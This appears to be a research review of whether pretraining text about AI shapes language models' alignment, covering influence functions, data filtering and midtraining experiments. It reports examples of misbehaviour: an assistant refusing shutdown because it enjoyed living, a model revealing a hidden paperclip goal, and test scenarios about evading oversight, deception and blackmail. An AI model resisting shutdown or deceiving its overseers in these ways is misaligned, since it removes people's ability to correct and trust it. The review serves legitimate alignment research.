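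The study's one clear mismatch shows why the choice of category matters. The OLMo 2 base model supported an open foreign policy, while its pretraining documents leaned slightly against it. The questionnaire's statements were mostly about the European Union, but the documents were mostly about American foreign policy and wars. An audit of AI discourse could go wrong in the same way if it counted stories about robot uprisings and then tested whether a chatbot flatters its users.

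### Which texts influence answers about shutdown

Another approach starts from a model's answer and looks for the training texts that made it more likely. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how an answer's probability would change if a given passage appeared in the training data once more:

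influence ≈ −(gradient of the answer's log-probability) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on the passage)

A gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the passage, and H describes how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters. The influence is high if learning to predict the passage would move the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

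In one of the answers, an early Anthropic assistant refused a user's request that it consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the passages that most influenced this answer were mostly science fiction about lifelike AI systems that often wanted to survive. The top passage was a scene in which Hal asks the departing astronauts why they can't stay, and the second was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For two answers in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI, nearly all the top passages came from articles on the catastrophic risks of AI.

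For a model of 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". The link to stories about AI appeared only in the larger model, which suggests that small models may not be a good guide to this effect. The results may also not hold for current assistants, which have had far more post-training than the early one that gave the answers. That assistant had been fine-tuned, whereas Grosse and colleagues calculated influences on pretrained models. They also searched only a fraction of the corpus.

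We also can't infer much about prevalence from a list of the most influential passages. The influence was spread over many passages, so a large category of weakly influential texts could matter more than the ones at the top. Even if a passage about AI strongly influenced an answer about AI, it may not have made the answer worse overall. For example, an assistant that agreed to shut down might be drawing on an essay about AI risk, since such essays explain why it should.

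Grosse and colleagues found that a sentence's influence on a model can depend on its word order, which a keyword count would miss. A made-up sentence naming the first president of an imaginary republic had a strong influence when the office came before the name. With the name first, its influence was no greater than that of the name alone. If this also holds for portrayals of AI, "the robot lied to its owner" would teach a model more about robots than "the owner heard a lie from the robot". The pattern may not hold there, because influence functions only approximate the effects of small changes near the end of training.

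### Does the assistant draw on portrayals of AI?

A model could learn that fictional AIs tend to be treacherous without acting treacherously as an assistant, just as a reader of crime novels doesn't expect real butlers to be murderers. Whether the association transfers depends on how the model represents the assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the view at Anthropic that best supports a transfer. On this view, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that persona.

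Marks and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence:

- *Stock goals.* They made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and it continued that the goal was making paperclips. This is a standard example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that post-training would have rewarded it.
- *Learning from descriptions.* In an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German did so when told to act as Pangolin, although its fine-tuning data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.
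- *Broad effects of narrow training.* Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm people. In one such case, researchers found an internal feature that drove the bad behaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

The German-speaking assistant is the best reply to the point about crime novels, because merely describing a character changed how the model played it. But that model had to be told it was Pangolin. Stories about HAL describe a different character, and they influence an assistant only to the extent that the model treats HAL and the assistant as alike.

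The same essay contains evidence that the assistant resembles people more than fictional AIs. In the models' internal representations, the assistant is close to helpful human professionals. One Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and a red tie. If the assistant is mainly a version of a human professional, text about librarians and doctors, which is far more common, may influence it more than text about robots. But features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active in conversations with the assistant, so it probably draws on both human professionals and AIs.

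Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is. At one extreme, the language model is a neutral simulator and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters it plays. At the other, it has goals of its own and the assistant is only a mask. In the second case, text about AI could still influence the mask, but an audit would reveal little about what is behind it. Marks and colleagues present evidence against both extremes. For example, a post-trained Claude model usually continues a prompt that contains no chat much as a base model would, but it refuses to continue instructions for making anthrax even when no assistant appears in the text.

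### Does post-training leave the association in place?

Tice and colleagues found that differences between models with different pretraining data shrank but persisted after identical post-training. Ceron and colleagues also found that OLMo 2 kept its political lean after post-training. This is weaker evidence because about 1.5% of conversations in the model's first post-training dataset were left-leaning and only 0.12% were right-leaning, so post-training may have reinforced the lean.

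Developers now use heavier post-training than either study covered. Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, or train their models on a written list of principles. Their safety examples also focused on misuse and toxicity rather than deception and power-seeking. In a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter pointed out that in the scenario *AI 2027*, reinforcement learning eventually uses more computing power than pretraining and begins to significantly affect the AI's character.

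Defenders can point out that persona-like behaviour has so far persisted as post-training has grown. Marks and colleagues say that their persona model didn't seem to become less predictive in 2025, when post-training expanded substantially. This is the impression of people who work with language models, not a measurement, and they expect that a very large expansion would give a model more opportunity to form goals that no persona has. The evidence on how much post-training can teach is also mixed. One study they cite found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, while another found that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

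### Why correlations don't settle it

Suppose an auditor finds that models trained on corpora with more misalignment discourse behave worse. Four problems would make it difficult to conclude that the text was responsible:

- *There are few corpora, and they are similar.* The policy scores of the pretraining corpora in Ceron and colleagues' study correlate at 0.97 to 0.99 with each other, so Dolma's scores would predict Falcon's answers about as well as those of Falcon's own corpus. To detect a true correlation of 0.5 between corpora and behaviour reliably, an auditor would need about 29 independent corpora, and there are nowhere near that many.
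- *Corpora share sources and filters.* Ceron and colleagues chose three models whose training data didn't overlap, but much of that data still came from Common Crawl. They found that OLMo 2 shares seven datasets with each of two other open models, so adding those models would contribute little independent evidence.
- *Themes occur together.* A corpus with more stories about hostile AI probably also has more science fiction, more forum arguments and more recent pages. Any of these could affect behaviour, and newer corpora also tend to go with newer post-training methods.
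- *The auditor may choose the category after seeing the behaviour.* If a model threatens to blackmail someone, a search of a trillion tokens will certainly find stories about blackmail. An auditor who tries 20 unrelated categories has a 64% chance that at least one correlates with the behaviour at the usual 5% significance level.

The last problem is the easiest to avoid. Researchers can publish the category, the type of share and the predicted behaviour before counting. Influence functions also partly avoid it, because they rank passages without anyone naming a category first. But Grosse and colleagues chose which answers to investigate, and alarming answers are the most likely to resemble stories about AI. Solving the other three problems requires experiments that change the text and keep everything else the same.

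### The case for filtering AI discourse and its critics

Some people who accept the argument want developers to remove much of the writing about dangerous AI from pretraining data, or give it less weight. They argue that this would cost little compared with training a large model, and that it could help even if each premise is only partly true. They usually also want developers to add stories about AI systems that help and protect people. Marks and colleagues favour such additions too, partly because fiction offers few examples of traits that an AI might need, such as being comfortable with being switched off.

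One objection is that a capable system may seek power whatever it has read, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference (instrumental convergence). If this is the main source of danger, filtering removes the early, showy forms of misbehaviour and leaves the serious one. Supporters of filtering reply that it would help to test this. If a model that had never read about power-seeking AI still sought power, imitation would be a much less likely explanation.

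Filtering could also remove knowledge that a model needs in order to behave well. For example, a model that has read about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the task, may recognise it as a known fault. A model that hasn't may still discover the exploit, and would have less context for understanding what its developers wanted. It would also be less useful for alignment research and less able to advise people on the risks of AI. Tice and colleagues similarly think their own filtered model probably knows little about the considerations involved in deceptive behaviour.

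A further worry is that filtering could hide warning signs. When narrow training on insecure code makes a model talk about enslaving people, its developers know something has gone wrong. If the model had learned to associate AI only with good conduct, the same training might produce a narrower fault that nobody noticed. However, Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI did not reduce this spread from narrow training to general misbehaviour.

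## Whether amounts of text predicted behaviour in controlled training runs

Controlled experiments on pretraining text are rare because every condition needs its own model. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000, per model. They found that text about AI changes a model's choices in situations that involve AI, but the amount of text poorly predicted the size of the change and sometimes even its direction.

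### Four models with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of DCLM followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining text:

- *Unfiltered:* the corpus as it was.
- *Filtered:* the corpus without the text that their blocklist flagged.
- *Misaligned text added:* the unfiltered corpus plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which an AI takes the harmful option.
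- *Aligned text added:* the unfiltered corpus plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which an AI takes the good option.

The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training text. To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an AI two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Claude based 2,671 of the questions on essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 on a textbook.

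The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. None covered the situations in the textbook questions, so those questions test whether the effect spreads to other situations. The team asked the models every question in eight ways, including both orders of the answers, because small models often favour whichever option comes first. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. Random guessing would give 50%.

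| Training text | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned text added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned text added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

In the base models, every change to the corpus moved the score in the direction expected under self-fulfilling misalignment, except that adding misaligned text made no difference on the textbook questions. After identical post-training, the model with added aligned text still did best by a wide margin, but the model with added misaligned text came second, ahead of both the unfiltered and the filtered model. An auditor ranking the four corpora by amount of misalignment discourse would have expected it to come last.

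The post-training results also contain some evidence that models apply what they have read about AI to themselves. The table shows results without a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation. Adding the prompt "You are an AI assistant" raised the unfiltered model's rate of misaligned choices from 35% to 41% on the article questions and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions, but raised the filtered model's rate by only about one point on each. However, the prompt made no difference to the model with added misaligned text, which should have had the worst associations with the word "AI".

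### Dose and effect

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the synthetic documents only late in training. They added 500 million tokens of them either during midtraining or afterwards, in a short extra stage of 1 billion tokens. The next table compares how all the changes affected scores on the article questions. The column for points per billion tokens gives the change in the base model's score divided by the number of tokens added or removed.

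| Change to the training text | Tokens | Base model | Points per billion tokens | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged text removed | About 50 billion | 31% | −0.3 | 31% |
| Misaligned text throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | +1.1 | 27% |
| Misaligned text in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67% | +45 | 45% |
| Misaligned text at the end | 0.5 billion | 74% | +58 | 46% |
| Aligned text throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | −6.5 | 13% |
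| Aligned text in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6% | −77 | 24% |
| Aligned text at the end | 0.5 billion | 1% | −88 | 15% |

The effect per token varies by a factor of about 300, so no simple rule can convert an amount of AI-related text into a change in behaviour. Timing explains much of the variation. Half a billion tokens at the end of training changed the base model more than about 5.5 billion tokens spread over the whole run did. One likely reason is that the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, starts high again in each late stage. Another is that little other text follows to dilute what the model has learned.

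After post-training, the advantage of late text mostly disappeared for aligned documents. The model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action 13% of the time, and the model trained on them only at the end did so 15% of the time. For misaligned documents, the direction of the effect depended on timing. Adding them late left the post-trained model about 10 points worse than the unfiltered model, while spreading eleven times as many throughout training left it 8 points better. An audit should therefore report the stage at which developers used each source, as well as the total number of tokens in the corpus.

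Removing 9.3% of the data may have had a weaker effect per token than adding 1% because the blocklist was imprecise. If we assume that only 5% of the removed text was misalignment discourse, the filter removed about 2.5 billion tokens of such discourse, and the 14-point improvement comes to 5.5 points per billion tokens. That is close to the 6.5 points for aligned text throughout training. The weak effect per token of filtering therefore doesn't show that natural text about AI has little influence.

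The models' scores only partly fit the idea that the natural corpus already contains so much misalignment discourse that more would hardly matter. If it did, adding misaligned documents should have had a small effect at any stage. Adding them throughout training did have a small effect, but adding them at the end raised scores from 45% to 74%.

### What the four models can't settle

Because the filter's blocklist was broad, the improvement could come from removing robot stories, safety essays, software tutorials or some combination of them. To find out, someone would have to train one model without misalignment discourse and another without an equal amount of neutral writing about AI. The filtered model probably didn't improve just because it failed to understand the questions, since that would have moved its score closer to 50%, and the score moved further away. It may have learned so little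 about AI systems that it chose what a decent person would do.

*How closely the added documents matched the test.* The large gain on the textbook questions shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. But Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about similar dangers, such as deception and evasion of oversight.

Two mixtures that matched the test less closely did far worse than the 500 million tokens of documents about the test situations. One contained 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction that the team rewrote to include a kind and steadfast AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The other contained 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character with an invented name. Tice and colleagues suggest that stories use many tokens for plot and scenery, and that a small model may not be able to apply a good example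 from everyday life to a high-stakes decision. An auditor who counted every favourable portrayal of AI equally would have expected the rewritten novels to help most.

Each condition was trained only once. The paper's error margins, mostly one or two points, cover variation across the eight ways of asking the questions but not variation between training runs. There is some sign of instability, since the model trained on misaligned documents throughout improved sharply early in midtraining, although the share of such documents hadn't changed. The team has no good explanation for this. A 36-point gap is convincing even with one run per condition, but a 6-point gap is not.

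The test questions were simple. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The right answers are therefore obvious to a capable model, and the test shows little about what a model would do over a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues trained several small models instead of fewer capable ones, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't carry out such tasks.

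The effects were fairly durable. The finished models' scores hardly changed after training on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. But on a separate personality test, post-training removed most of the differences between the models in traits such as psychopathy.

Scores for other developers' models show how much factors other than text about AI affect this test. Llama 2 7B chose the misaligned action on 44% of the article questions, while OLMo 3 7B, trained without the synthetic documents, did so on 15%. That gap is larger than the one that 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents produced, after post-training, between the unfiltered model and its counterpart. Someone comparing corpora from different developers could easily attribute such a gap to text about AI when it came from the rest of the training.

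### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, or about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received reasoning training, which rewarded correct answers in mathematics and coding. The researchers left out safety training because it might have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

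The results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The two-choice questions of Tice and colleagues | The aligned-text model did best and the misaligned-text model worst, with smaller gaps than in the original experiment |
| Chat tests, such as deception in conversations from ChatGPT | The two models scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model without the documents |
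| Tests with longer tasks, such as impossible coding problems that tempt a model to cheat | On average, no significant difference between the three models |

In the chat tests, the model trained on misaligned documents did better than the one trained on aligned documents on questions that required concern for people's long-term well-being, but the aligned-text model did better in a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail someone. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by making alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaves. If so, the amount of text about AI safety would predict chat behaviour better than the amount of misalignment discourse, and more safety text would improve that behaviour.

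The test seriously weakens any attempt to infer a commercial chatbot's behaviour from a count of alignment-relevant text. In a model far more capable than those of Tice and colleagues, hundreds of millions of highly targeted tokens made no consistent difference to the behaviour that matters most. But the test doesn't show that text about AI has no effect. The researchers tried one kind of document, inserted it at one stage, and note that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. They also didn't test whether the documents made a model better at noticing that it was being tested.

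### When more toxic text led to less toxic output

Toxic text is a clearer case of a count predicting the wrong direction. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in five-percentage-point steps and trained each mixture twice with different random seeds.

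Before post-training, the model's output was more toxic when its training data included 4chan text, as a count would suggest. On prompts about minority groups, output toxicity averaged 41 on a scale of 0 to 100 without 4chan text and 50 when it made up 10% of the training data. The team then applied two common post-training methods, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers.

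| Share of 4chan text | Toxicity after supervised fine-tuning | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

Fine-tuning made little difference at any share. DPO hardly helped the model trained on C4 alone, but after DPO the models trained with 10% or 15% 4chan text were the least toxic of all. The team also tried steering, in which they found the pattern of internal activity associated with toxic text and pushed the model away from it as it wrote. With weak steering, toxicity was 36 for the C4 model and 16 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text.

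Li, Chen and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has far more concepts to represent than internal dimensions, so rare concepts share space with unrelated ones. If a model has seen little toxic text, suppressing toxicity also damages other abilities, whereas a model that has seen a lot can represent toxicity more separately. In line with this, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the C4 model. The difference was small, but larger in the parts of the model that steering uses.

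This could explain why Tice and colleagues' model with misaligned text throughout its training ended up better than the unfiltered one, but not why the same kind of text made the final model worse when it came late in training. The toxicity experiment also used very small models and large doses of text from one exceptionally abusive forum. These results don't show that developers should add more hostile-AI stories to a corpus, or that a corpus with fewer of them yields a safer chatbot.

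### Follow-up experiments from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment with new random seeds or a more precise filter. Most follow-up work instead trains an existing base model on synthetic documents, with mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discuss a written specification of how the models should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could adopt different values, depending on the specification their documents described. The method also reduced misbehaviour in tests where models act on their own.

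The most thorough test of dose is by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, who used up to 1 billion midtraining tokens and models of up to 110 billion parameters. In an invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages:

1. One model trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew.
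2. Both then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't reveal which motive was right.
3. The team tested them on decisions where the two motives lead to different crews.

With 190 million tokens of documents, the charter model chose the fair crew 90% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had therefore determined a choice that the examples left open. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the charter model chose the fair crew 13% of the time. Across three models, changing the mix of examples had more effect than even large changes in the amount of midtraining text.

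When asked about the charter, the charter model still described and endorsed it about as often as before. A chatbot's answers about its values may therefore show what its training documents said about AI without showing how it will act. The two-choice questions used by Tice and colleagues fall somewhere between asking a model about its values and observing its behaviour, since the model has to make a decision but the decision has no consequences.

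The content of the documents mattered as well as their number. The team left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the example decisions. For the largest model, the documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when the team replaced stories of dispatchers applying the clauses with text of equal token length that only described the clauses. Baines and colleagues caution that they trained most models only once, and that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones they used.

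Models given equal amounts of material can still train on different numbers of tokens. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares documents that encourage compassion for animals with questions and answers of similar content. The model given questions and answers learned only from the answers, so it trained on about 190,000 relevant tokens, while the model given documents trained on 5.12 million. If the documents work better in such a comparison, the reason could be their form or the 27-fold difference in tokens.

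Other results that Baines and colleagues review are also mixed. Researchers at Anthropic found that training a model on documents about its constitution, a written list of its principles, improved its behaviour in tests with longer tasks, and that the gains could survive reinforcement learning. Another team found that such documents helped in several settings, but helped less when a model had to resist pressure. All these studies used synthetic documents written to have an effect, so they provide little evidence of how strongly the scattered stories, essays and forum posts in an ordinary corpus influence a model.
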